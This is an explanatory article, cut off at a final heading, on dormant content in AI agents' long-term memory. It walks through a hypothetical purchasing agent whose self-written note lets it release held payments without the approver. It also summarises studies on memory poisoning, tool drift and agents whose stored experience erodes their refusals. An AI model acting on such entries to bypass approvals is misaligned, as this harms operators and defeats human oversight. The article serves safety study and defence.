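# Dormant content in the long-term memory of AI agents

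## What does it mean for content in an agent's memory to be dormant?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as write text. Many agents have a long-term memory, which is text or data saved in one session that the agent can read in later ones. An item in that memory is dormant if it has not changed any of the agent's decisions so far but would change one in some situation that can still occur. For example, instructions for dealing with a flooded server room are dormant until the room floods. The operator, who is the person or firm that runs the agent, may want the memory to hold such content. Dormant content becomes a safety problem when nobody intended the change it would cause, because the operator has no occasion to notice it during the agent's ordinary work.

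### Why agents have a memory

In the loop, a program sends the model some text. The model answers with more text or a request to use a tool, such as to send an email or edit a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents. It contrasts agents, which perform actions, with chat assistants, which describe them.

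This loop doesn't alter the model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, were fixed in training, and its only information about the current task is in its context, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The context is lost when the session ends. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the machinery that developers build around models, call the result "partial amnesia", because the model retains what it learned in training but nothing from yesterday's conversation. Writing each day's events into the weights would be a poor remedy. According to the review, changing even a single fact there requires retraining or special editing, which risks side effects on other abilities, and the same weights have to serve millions of users with different histories.

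Developers therefore give the agent a memory store outside the model. Zhou and colleagues sort its contents by what they preserve: the state of an unfinished task, the record of what happened in earlier runs, general knowledge that outlasts any one run, and the habits and preferences of particular users. Content can move between these categories. For example, an agent may record a failed payment and later turn that record into a general rule about payments of that type. The rule then applies to situations that the original case did not cover.

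Early systems kept the whole history, or a summary of it, in the context. The context fills up quickly, so most practical systems now keep recent material there and leave the rest in a store. Memory that the program puts into the context at the start of every session is *always-loaded*. Memory that enters only when a search or the agent fetches it is *on-demand*, and the step that selects it is *retrieval*. If retrieval misses the right item, the agent behaves as though the item had never been in its memory.

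### One design in detail: OpenClaw

Shapira and colleagues built their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, tools and a memory. The memory is a set of plain text files in a folder called the workspace, which makes it easy to follow what the model sees and when.

A session begins with files that define the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md holds the name and manner, USER.md holds the user's preferences, and AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* explains why the agent needs these files: "You wake up fresh each session." The project's documents differ on who may write the instructions. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* allows only humans to write them, while the default *AGENTS.md* instructs the agent to add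 the lessons it learns to that file. Shapira and colleagues ran agents that could edit every file in the workspace, including their own instructions.

The next file, MEMORY.md, is the curated memory, with durable facts, standing decisions and short summaries. OpenClaw loads it only in private sessions with the user, because it contains personal matters that strangers should not see. An agent in a group chat therefore works without any decision rules in MEMORY.md, and may act differently there than it does alone with its user. Content can also be left out of the context because the file is too long. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, when MEMORY.md outgrows its budget, the program leaves the file whole on disk and shortens the copy that goes into the context. An entry (a single item in the store) beyond the cut is still in the memory, but it is no longer in the model's context when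 the session starts.

Detailed notes go into daily logs, one file per date. The documentation is inconsistent about the newest logs. According to the overview, today's and yesterday's logs load when a fresh session starts, but according to the architecture page, all logs load only on recall. Older logs are on-demand memory in both descriptions. The agent reaches them with a search tool that combines similarity of meaning with exact word matching. The tool ranks results partly by age, with a weight that halves every 30 days, and partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that the writer of an entry may attach to it. Entries in the curated files can also carry trigger phrases. When an incoming message matches an entry's phrases strongly enough, OpenClaw adds the entry to the context without a search by the agent, up to three entries per turn.

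An OpenClaw agent takes notes as it works. Before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation to save space, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. A scheduled background process, which the developers call "dreaming", then moves some of the accumulated notes into MEMORY.md and merges duplicates. This is a form of *consolidation*, the rewriting of many entries into fewer, more general ones. To qualify, a note must pass thresholds that include how often the agent has recalled it and how varied the queries that retrieved it were. The process also excludes material from untrusted sources. Because the thresholds favour notes the agent uses often, a note about a rare situation will usually stay in the logs unless the user asks for it to go into MEMORY.md.

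### Memory in the commercial assistants

The makers of the main assistants offer something similar but reveal less about how it works. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late 2026 ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate saved memories, while the newer one keeps a broad summary up to date. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because the assistant does not retain every detail of past chats. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor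 that shaped the reply.

Anthropic's Claude can search a user's earlier conversations on request. It also carries remembered context into new chats and into tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, according to the company's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can review and edit what it has saved. Google's Gemini saves information that users enter on a settings page or ask it to remember in conversation, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It can also refer to past chats, and Google turns this setting on by default, so anyone who doesn't change it builds up a memory without having decided to.

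### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example of how dormancy arises, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that checks invoices against orders, answers suppliers' emails and pays bills. Its memory store has 2,000 entries, including delivery addresses, discount terms and a note that one supplier always invoices late. Some payments carry a hold, which blocks them until a particular employee, the approver, has looked at them. One memory entry reads: "Payment holds may be released when the approver is away, because a delay once cost us a supplier."

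The agent drew the lesson in this entry from a real event, when a supplier left after a late payment, and nobody planted it. On an ordinary day the entry makes no difference. Most invoices carry no hold, and when one does, the approver is at her desk and the agent sends it to her, as it would have done without the entry. The entry affects the decision only if a held payment comes up while she is away, which seldom happens. The agent may then release money that it would otherwise have left blocked.

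The situation in which a dormant entry changes what the agent does is its *trigger situation*. A little notation makes the idea exact. Let *M* be the memory store, *e* an entry in it and *s* a situation, and let *A*(*M*, *s*) be what the agent decides in *s* when it has *M* as its memory. Because a model's output varies from run to run, *A* is best read as a set of probabilities over the possible decisions. The entry *e* is dormant if

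- *A*(*M*, *s*) = *A*(*M* without *e*, *s*) for every situation *s* that the agent has met so far, and
- *A*(*M*, *s*) ≠ *A*(*M* without *e*, *s*) for at least one situation *s* that can still occur.

An agent's *effective disposition* is *A*(*M*, *s*) across all possible situations, including those the agent has never met. It depends on both the model and the memory, so it can change while the weights stay the same. In the example, it changed when the agent wrote the entry, perhaps months before any payment could reveal the change. Such a change is called *drift* if the operator did not intend it. If the finance director had dictated the same sentence as company policy, the agent would have the same disposition, but the change would not be drift because it was intended.

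The definition should compare the agent's decisions, not its exact wording, because almost any extra text in the context can slightly change how a model phrases its output. It also has to apply to groups of entries as well as single ones. If the agent wrote the lesson down twice, removing either copy alone changes nothing, and the lesson's effect shows only when both are removed.

How much harm the entry can do depends on what the agent is able to do. OpenClaw's developers caution that memory "does not enforce policy" and direct users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits. A note that loosens a rule can't override those limits. If the payment system won't lift a hold without the approver's own login, an agent that tries to follow the entry will fail. For notes about permissions and approvals, OpenClaw recommends recording when the note applies, when it expires and who is responsible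 for it. The purchasing agent's entry has a condition but no expiry date or owner.

OpenClaw also has a feature that openly stores instructions until a particular event occurs, which a dormant entry does by accident. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes instructions such as a reminder to confirm who is responsible for a rollback (undoing a software release) whenever someone mentions the launch checklist. The user can list and cancel these instructions. By default, each one expires after 90 days and can fire at most three times, and fixed code checks whether its keywords have come up. A sentence in a notes file has none of these limits, and the model has to judge whether the condition holds.

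### Out of view, or in view and idle

Suppose the sentence about payment holds is in a daily log from last spring. While processing an ordinary invoice, the agent looks up the supplier's terms or doesn't search at all, and the log stays on disk. The model's input is then the same as it would be without the entry, so the entry cannot affect the result. The sentence takes effect only if a search retrieves it on the day the approver is away and the model then follows it. An entry can also change a decision without being followed, if it takes another entry's place in the search results.

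If the same sentence is in MEMORY.md, OpenClaw puts it in front of the model at the start of every private session. The sentence is still dormant while the approver is at her desk, because its condition is not met, but the model won't have to find it by search on the day the condition is met. However, a sentence that is present for every invoice has more chances to affect routine work. The model might mention it in an email or start to treat holds in general as less binding. The entry would then no longer be dormant, and the operator would have something to notice.

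### What dormant content is not

Dormant entries are easy to confuse with stale ones. An entry is stale if it no longer matches the world, and dormant if it has not yet changed a decision. A supplier's old bank details are stale but active if the agent uses them and the next payment goes to the wrong account. An entry can also be both stale and dormant, like the phone number of an emergency contact who has since left the firm. The sentence about payment holds is not stale, because the delay happened and the supplier did leave.

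Not every unused entry is dormant. The purchasing agent may have a note that a sales representative enjoys sailing, which will never affect a purchase. That note cannot be distinguished from the one about holds using a log of what the agent has used, since neither has affected anything so far. Telling them apart requires a judgement about situations that have not happened.

Dormant memory content most closely resembles conditional behaviour trained into a model's weights. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study of such behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, on deception that persists through safety training. Both can stay hidden until the right situation arises. Knowledge in weights is spread over billions of parameters and present in every copy of the model, whereas a memory entry belongs to one deployed agent and arrives after the model's developers have finished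 testing it. In OpenClaw, the entry is a line that the user can delete with a text editor, though copies may remain elsewhere. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that removing a chat does not necessarily remove a saved memory made from it, and a purchasing agent that has summarised its notes may hold the same lesson in two files.

The manufacturer judges its agent by how well it matches invoices, answers suppliers and pays bills on time each day. An agent without the entry would build up the same record. A year of clean accounts is good evidence that the agent handles ordinary purchases well, but it doesn't show what the agent would do about a held payment when the approver is absent if that situation hasn't come up. The manufacturer will probably still rely on that record when it decides whether to let the agent handle larger sums.

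## How can a memory entry leave routine work unchanged and alter a rare decision?

An entry affects a decision only if someone (usually the agent) writes it, the store keeps it, retrieval puts it in the context, and the model acts on it. If any step fails, the agent decides as it would have without the entry.

Psychologists divide remembering to do something later into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adopts this division and warns that an agent can remember the right intention and still not act at the right time. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can retain an intention while doing other work and act on it only when its cue or time arrives. Both papers concern intentions that a user wants the agent to have, but an unwanted dormant entry goes through the same four steps.

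### Writing and keeping the entry

An entry's wording affects when it is retrieved and when it is applied. The payment-hold entry mentions holds, an approver and her absence, so a search about those things will probably find it. It also includes a condition, so a model that reads it can disregard it while she is at her desk. If the agent had written "be flexible about holds" instead, the entry would apply to every held payment, and the manufacturer would probably notice its effects much sooner.

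Some systems delete entries that the agent seldom uses. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents that stored past tasks and reused them as examples. The first agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, the second predicted a car's path, and the third identified network attacks. One rule deleted any record that the agent had retrieved too seldom during a recent period. When the researchers also stored only correct results, this rule cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302, and the agent's accuracy stayed at about 39%. The network agent's memory shrank from 860 records to 148, and its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

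Most of the deleted records therefore added little to average performance. A rule like this would probably remove the sentence about payment holds, but it would also remove the instructions for a flooded server room. Measuring accuracy on ordinary tasks would not reveal that loss. Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes records with a history of poor results. That rule applies only to records the agent has retrieved a minimum number of times, so it cannot remove a record that no search has returned.

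*Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that a small set of stored items can receive a large share of all retrievals while many others are rarely retrieved. Low use alone would therefore not make the payment-hold entry stand out among the agent's 2,000 entries.

### Retrieval by similarity

Most on-demand memory relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a separate model computes from text. Developers train that model so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The program computes an embedding for each entry when it stores the entry. When a task arrives, the program computes an embedding for the task's text, or for a search phrase the agent has written, and compares it with the embedding of every entry.

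The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. For a query with embedding *q* and an entry with embedding *v*,

cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the denominator is the product of the lengths of the arrows that the two lists represent. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

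Under the *top-k* rule, the program puts the *k* highest-scoring entries into the context and leaves out the rest. The value of *k* is often small. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the health-records agent retrieved four past cases for each task and the driving agent retrieved one. A program may also apply a *threshold*, a minimum score that an entry must reach to be retrieved.

Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves five entries per task. The table gives invented scores for eight of its entries on three tasks, and the other 1,992 entries score below 0.40.

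| Entry | Match an invoice to an order | Held payment, approver at her desk | Held payment, approver away |
|---|---|---|---|
| This supplier always invoices late | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accept gasket deliveries up to 2% short | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Invoices must quote the order number | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 2% discount for payment within ten days | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Deliveries for plant 2 go to the north gate | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
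| Send held payments to the approver with the invoice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Payment holds may be released when the approver is away | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| The approver works Monday to Thursday | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

For the ordinary invoice, the payment-hold entry ranks seventh and stays out of the context. When a payment is on hold and the approver is away, it ranks first. In the middle column, the approver is at her desk, so the entry's condition is not met, but the entry still ranks second because the task is about a held payment. Similarity reflects an entry's topic much better than it reflects whether the entry's condition is true. The entry therefore enters the context, and the outcome depends on whether the model reads the condition and recognizes that it is not met.

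A threshold of 0.75 would give similar results here, returning nothing for the ordinary invoice and the same two entries for both held payments. But the top-*k* rule returns five entries however poorly they match, so an entry's rank depends on the rest of the store as well as on the task. If the manufacturer deleted two of the top five entries for ordinary invoices, the unchanged payment-hold entry would move up to fifth place and enter the context every day.

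The entry's effect also depends on when the agent searches its memory. The agent may search when the invoice arrives and learn only later, from an automatic reply, that the approver is on holiday. Unless it searches again, the entry won't be in the context when the agent decides.

None of this applies to a sentence in always-loaded memory. Only its unmet condition keeps it from affecting routine work, so the model has to ignore it correctly thousands of times in a row.

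### How often the effect appears

The chance that the entry changes the decision in a randomly chosen task is the product of three probabilities:

P(effect) = P(trigger) × P(retrieved given trigger) × P(acted on given retrieved)

An agent has "acted on" an entry if having the entry in its context changes its decision in the trigger situation. If the agent would have released the payment anyway, the entry had no effect.

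Suppose a held payment and an absent approver coincide once in 2,000 tasks, a search then returns the entry 80% of the time, and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases. The agent would release a payment because of the entry in 1/2,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.00024 of tasks, or about one in 4,200. At 100 invoices a week, that is about once in 42 weeks, so the manufacturer would almost never see the agent misbehave. But when a payment is held and the approver is absent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so a fraudulent supplier who knew when the approver was on holiday would succeed about half the time. An evaluator would likewise need far more test runs to find the problem with routine tasks than with tasks that recreate those two conditions.

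Putting the sentence in always-loaded memory raises the chance of retrieval to 100%. The effect then appears in 60% of trigger situations, or about one task in 3,300.

All these numbers are invented. No published experiment measures the three probabilities together for an ordinary working agent, but there is evidence on each separately.

### How narrow an entry's relevance is

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of single memories in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*. The memories were records of web pages that an agent had visited. A model answered each question with and without a given memory in its context, while the surrounding text stayed the same. This is the comparison between *A*(*M*, *s*) and *A*(*M* without *e*, *s*) in the definition of dormancy, but with a score for the answer in place of the decision. The score was the same both times in 84.8% of 1,157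 memory-question pairs.

Across the whole store, most memories were also relevant to few questions or none. Of 1,889 memories, 165 contained the specific answer to at least one of 75 questions, and the median memory in that group answered only one. These memories helped in 36% of the pairs where they contained the answer, compared with 9.4% when the same memories were paired with random questions.

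The 84.8% figure overstates how often a memory is irrelevant. In 70% of the random pairs, the model got the question wrong both with and without the memory, so the score could not show whether the memory had any influence. The questions also asked only for facts in a single reply and required no action. On two coding benchmarks, the researchers found no measurable effect of memory. The study supports the limited claim that a memory's usefulness depends on the task and that a score averaged over many tasks hides this.

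### Whether a search finds the entry when it matters

The 80% in the example may be too high. Yang and colleagues ranked every memory in their store by similarity to each question and checked how many of the memories containing the answer reached the top ten. The best embedding method placed 40% of them there on average. Random ranking would place about 1% there, so the method worked, but it still missed most of the memories containing the answer. Similarity also correlated only weakly (0.09) with how much a memory would help. A one-sentence entry that names holds, approvers and absence should be easier to find than a long web page with the answer buried in it, although the study did not test such short entries.

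Search does worse when the trigger situation and the entry use different words. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this with long conversations in which a remark should shape a much later reply, although the message prompting that reply has little in common with the remark on the surface. *JustMem* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a simple search-based memory fell from 63.8% on LoCoMo, an older benchmark that mostly asks for facts from long conversations, to 15.7% on Locomo-Plus. The purchasing agent faces the same difficulty if the held payment arrives as "blocked pending sign-off" and the calendar says the approver is "on parental leave".

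Other texts in the store can also keep an entry out of search results. When embeddings have many dimensions, a few texts tend to appear in the results for many queries. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes this to the geometry of such spaces and finds that the effect grows as dimensions are added. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) describes the other side of this effect, where popular topics fill the results and push out texts on niche topics, some of which a search may never return. A purchasing agent's memory is mostly about routine purchases, so an entry about a rare situation could easily be one of those texts. If its embedding were near the centre of the store, the entry would instead turn up in searches unrelated to holds.

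Developers are working to make agents better at retrieving memories when they become relevant. *T-Mem* (2026) gives each memory triggers that link it to situations where it may matter later. Its accuracy was only 5.45 points lower on the newer benchmark than on LoCoMo. Methods like this help an agent remember a user's allergy at the right moment. They would presumably also help it find the payment-hold entry on the day the approver is away, so better retrieval could make unwanted dormant entries more likely to take effect.

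### Whether the agent acts on what it finds

For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the input was to the one in the record the agent had retrieved from memory, and how similar the two outputs were. As the memory grew and the agent found closer matches, its outputs became more like the recorded ones. The researchers call this *experience-following*. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and the same pattern appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

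Agents also copied errors. When the health-records agent saved every result, right or wrong, its accuracy was 13%, compared with 17% for an agent with a small fixed memory of correct cases and 39% for one that saved only results that matched the known answers. In the driving task, replacing the agent's stored outputs with correct ones immediately improved performance, which suggests that errors in the records had lowered it. However, some records had little influence on the output even though they closely matched the new task.

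A dormant entry therefore has the most influence when the new situation resembles the old one. A stored case in which the agent released a hold while the approver was away would most influence the agent the next time she was away. But the study examined past cases used as examples. An entry that states a general rule may work differently, because the rule can apply to situations that look nothing like the one it came from.

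*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers gave agents a history of past cases, let them form a general policy from it, and then set them new tasks. In one condition, every case was locally valid and had ended well, but the researchers had selected the cases to make the agent generalize too broadly. In a customer-support scenario, for example, merging two tickets is right when the account and order numbers match. If the history also includes unverified merges that happened to turn out well, the agent can learn to merge too readily.

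The resulting memories left ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the correct action in 99.4% of tasks where the lesson applied, but in only 26.7% of tasks where it did not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%. An evaluator who tested only the familiar kind of task would have missed the problem in both agents. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out this contrast, so the results show that it can be very large, but not how often it occurs in deployed agents.

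Pan and colleagues also checked whether the behaviour followed from what the memory recommended. Another model read each memory together with a task and named the action that the memory supported, judging every task separately because one memory can support different actions in different tasks. In the over-wide-lesson condition, Claude took the wrong action 83.4% of the time when the memory supported it and 10.6% of the time when it did not. For DeepSeek, the figures were 90.5% and 37.0%. The agent handled all of these tasks correctly both without any memory and with a sound one. This association doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the action, but it fits the idea that the chance of acting on an entry depends on both the entry and the situation.

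A smaller test in the same work used a store of separate records and a search that returned two of them. The search returned at least one forged record in every case, but a typical history had four records, three of them forged, so it could hardly have done otherwise. The agent took the wrong action in 110 of 219 tasks (50.2%). This result is more informative because it shows that the agent made the right decision about half the time even with a forged record in its context.

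Agents also fail to act on memories that users want them to use. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users.

Researchers asked the agent directly about each user preference and, in a separate session, gave it a task where the preference should matter but wasn't mentioned. For instance, an agent that knows a user has a pollen allergy might have to suggest a place for a spring picnic. The best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole history in its context, and on 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations.

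Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which the Mem0 agent knew a preference but failed to act on it. In 30.7% of them, the agent succeeded once the researchers gave it the original conversation, so the search had failed. In another 53.0%, it succeeded only when they stated the preference outright. In the remaining 16.2%, it failed even then. The payment-hold entry is already a plain statement, so the second of these obstacles doesn't apply to it.

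Results on conversations support the same conclusion. *JustMem* also reports that accuracy for a model with the whole conversation in its context, where no search could miss anything, falls from 57.2% on LoCoMo to 21.7% on the newer benchmark. *T-Mem* reports a drop of about 45 points for commercial models in the same setting. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, but a model can evidently fail to use an always-loaded entry when it is relevant.

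A dormant entry may therefore have no effect even in its trigger situation, which makes it less dangerous on each occasion but harder to rule out. With the 48% from the example, the chance that two absences of the approver pass without incident is 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%. A manufacturer that saw the agent handle both correctly would have only weak evidence that the agent's memory was sound.

### Effects outside the stated condition

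*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that an entry can affect a decision even when its condition is not met, contrary to what this account has assumed so far. The researchers placed memories about a user's private life in the context of agents doing professional work, and examined the settings the agents chose when they used a tool. In one case, the user liked to skim novels and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue. The risk was that the memory would lead the agent to choose the "quick" data check over the "comprehensive" one.

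Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios, built around traits such as impatience, thrift and comfort with risk. The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed the trait. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with the trait memories and 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. The drift also appeared with three widely used memory systems, which often dropped a memory's private context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

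These rates describe a worst case, because the researchers rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible. They don't estimate how often drift occurs in practice. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the memory and the tool. When they moved the memories to other scenarios and removed this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above its 7% rate with neutral memories.

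But the drift was selective. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged the 10% whose settings seemed to match one of the traits. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. A memory about thrift can thus leave an agent's use of most tools unchanged but alter its choice when a tool offers a cheap option and a safe one. By the definition of dormancy, any situation in which an entry changes a decision is a trigger situation, so the entry's real trigger can be much wider than a reader would guess from its wording.

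Even irrelevant text has some effect. When Yang and colleagues added memories to randomly chosen questions, 14.5% of correct answers became wrong and 11.8% of wrong answers became correct. Some of those memories contained useful information, and they were typically thousands of words long, so a single sentence should disturb the model far less. But a sentence that is always loaded has many chances to change a decision. If the payment-hold entry changed one routine decision in 1,000, it would change routine decisions about three times as often as it released a payment in the approver's absence. The manufacturer would then have some routine errors to investigate, but those errors might not point to an entry on payment holds.

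## How does such content build up when nobody plants it?

The purchasing agent itself wrote the sentence about payment holds while working. Agents constantly take notes, and any note may later matter in a situation nobody anticipated. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes by which text enters an agent's long-term memory. The paper studies these routes because attackers can exploit them, but an agent's honest mistakes enter by the same routes.

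### Four routes into memory

| Route | What starts the write | What determines the wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit saving | An instruction to remember something | The instruction | The finance director tells the agent to remember that plant 2 closes in August |
| Saving under a standing instruction | Any text the agent meets as it works | The model's judgement of what is worth keeping | The agent reads a supplier's email and notes the new discount terms |
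| Compaction of a long session | A full context or the end of the session | The prompt for the summary and the model that writes it | A day with forty invoices becomes half a page |
| Turning experience into a procedure | An unfamiliar task, a corrected mistake or a success | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The agent settles a dispute over a short delivery and writes down the steps for next time |

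Unless someone explicitly saves a particular sentence, the model decides what to keep and how to word it, and the operator may never see the result. The standing instructions for these decisions are often vague. Dash and colleagues cite a version of OpenClaw that told the agent to save relevant or important information, which leaves the model to decide what qualifies. They also found that agents typically don't check the model's decision to save something before writing it to memory.

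According to Dash and colleagues, a model that compacts a session into a summary treats repetition as a sign of importance, and an attacker can exploit this by repeating a false claim. The same bias could distort a summary even without an attacker. If a late payment leads to thirty anxious emails in a week, the summary may give more weight to the danger of delay than to a rule about holds that appeared once.

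An agent can also save text that its user has never read. OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule to check email, news feeds and other sources, a feature called the heartbeat. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version from January 2026 in which this background work shared a session with the user's conversation but was mostly invisible in the chat window. The test agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read a misleading forum post during a background check and then did unrelated tasks. Some users then asked the agent to save its notes but didn't mention the post.

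When the user didn't ask the agents to save anything, none of them saved the post's claim. After a casual "jot down anything interesting from today", they saved it in 26.7% of runs, and after an explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md, in 91.1%. After that explicit request, the agents followed the claim in 75.6% of later sessions, or 42.2% if they could search the web. The researchers had planted the posts and added approving comments to make them credible, so these rates don't describe ordinary reading. But the request to save was ordinary, and it led the agent to save material that the user didn't know it had seen.

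### How a lesson loses its qualifier

Consolidation can turn accurate notes into a wrong rule. Suppose that the purchasing agent's daily logs contain these two notes:

- 4 March: "A held payment went out nine days late because the approver was away. The supplier has stopped dealing with us."
- 19 March: "Approver away again. The finance director checked the invoice herself and let me release the hold, this once."

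Both are true, but a background process later merges them into the entry from the example: "Payment holds may be released when the approver is away, because a delay once cost us a supplier." The merged entry omits the director's permission, and "once" now refers to the lost supplier instead of the release. Another round of shortening could produce "Release payment holds when the approver is away", which would turn a single exception into a standing rule.

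The merged entry leaves out the director's permission, which changes nothing until the approver is next away, so ordinary supervision tends to miss the omission. If the entry had left out the approver's absence instead, it would have applied to every hold, and the manufacturer would soon have noticed.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that a memory system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. To measure the resulting loss, they fed ten memory systems 50 sessions of generated conversation with facts inserted. By the last session, a memory that summarised the conversations had lost 88% of the facts when GPT-4o-mini maintained it and 56% when the newer GPT-6 Luna did. A memory that repeatedly consolidated its notes lost 88% with GPT-4o-mini and 97% with GPT-6 Luna. Systems that stored the original text lost none, though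 they often answered with an outdated value when a fact had changed.

A better model helped most when it could manage its own notes. In that setup, the loss fell from 76% with GPT-4o-mini to 9% with GPT-6 Luna. Routine maintenance could also do damage. In the worst case, replacing the memory-maintaining model at session 30 lowered the share of stored facts still present at session 50 by 64 percentage points.

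In these tests, the agents' accuracy fell as sessions accumulated, but they kept giving well-formed answers. When Zhu and colleagues set tasks that depended on a lost fact, only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for it. The researchers tested recall of facts and did not measure safety or check whether rules kept their conditions. Their results show that rewriting can discard a lot of detail without an obvious sign in the replies. This makes the payment-hold example plausible but doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

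### Experience from harmless work

Accurate records of successful work can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories only with records of harmless tasks, then gave the agents harmful tasks. For the web test, they drew reusable workflows from 812 harmless tasks on realistic websites, then gave the agent 100 harmful browser tasks, such as fraud. The agent retrieved three stored items at each step. For the household test, agents in a simulated home learned from 269 harmless tasks and then faced 269 hazardous ones.

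The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out.

| Model | Web, no memory | Web, with memory | Household, no memory | Household, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

The rates also rose for three smaller Qwen models. To check whether any longer prompt would have the same effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length. In that experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web tasks with memories, 38% with the extra instructions, and 37% with neither. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the memories.

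In other runs, the memory grew as the agents worked, and the researchers tested safety every 20 steps on household tasks and every 10 on web tasks. Harmful actions became more frequent early on, and no model returned to its starting level. One agent, built on Qwen3-32B, ran for more than 800 steps. Its rate of harmful actions on another web benchmark rose slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%, and the increase did not reverse.

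The memories contain advice on how to complete tasks but not on when to refuse them. One prompt from the household test includes the advice to locate an object before using it, followed by a task to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The advice is sound for a desk lamp, but here it helps the agent do something dangerous. When three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, they attributed most of them to this sort of transfer. In 5% of GPT-4o's web cases and 39% of Claude's household cases, however, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, allowing it to complete a task it would otherwise have failed. That part of the increase in unsafe responses reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm.

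Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the agents still did their routine work well in these runs. They report success on harmless tasks only for a separate experiment, in which they added records of harmful requests to the memory. In that experiment, records of refusals limited the rise in harmful actions but also lowered the agent's success on harmless tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a collection of real software bugs three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies in its context, and 54.4% with them. It produced the harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. The main text doesn't compare the agent's bug fixing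 with and without the strategies, so this experiment also doesn't show whether the agent remained as good at its ordinary work.

Many of the entries in both studies are not strictly dormant. A stored workflow is meant to change ordinary decisions, and it may do so every day. It also affects how the agent responds to harmful requests, but this effect stays hidden until someone makes one. A firm whose coding agent receives only bug reports would see the agent using the stored strategies, but would have no chance to notice that it had stopped refusing harmful requests. Entries in constant use can therefore cause the agent's effective disposition to drift.

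### Shortcuts that earn good ratings

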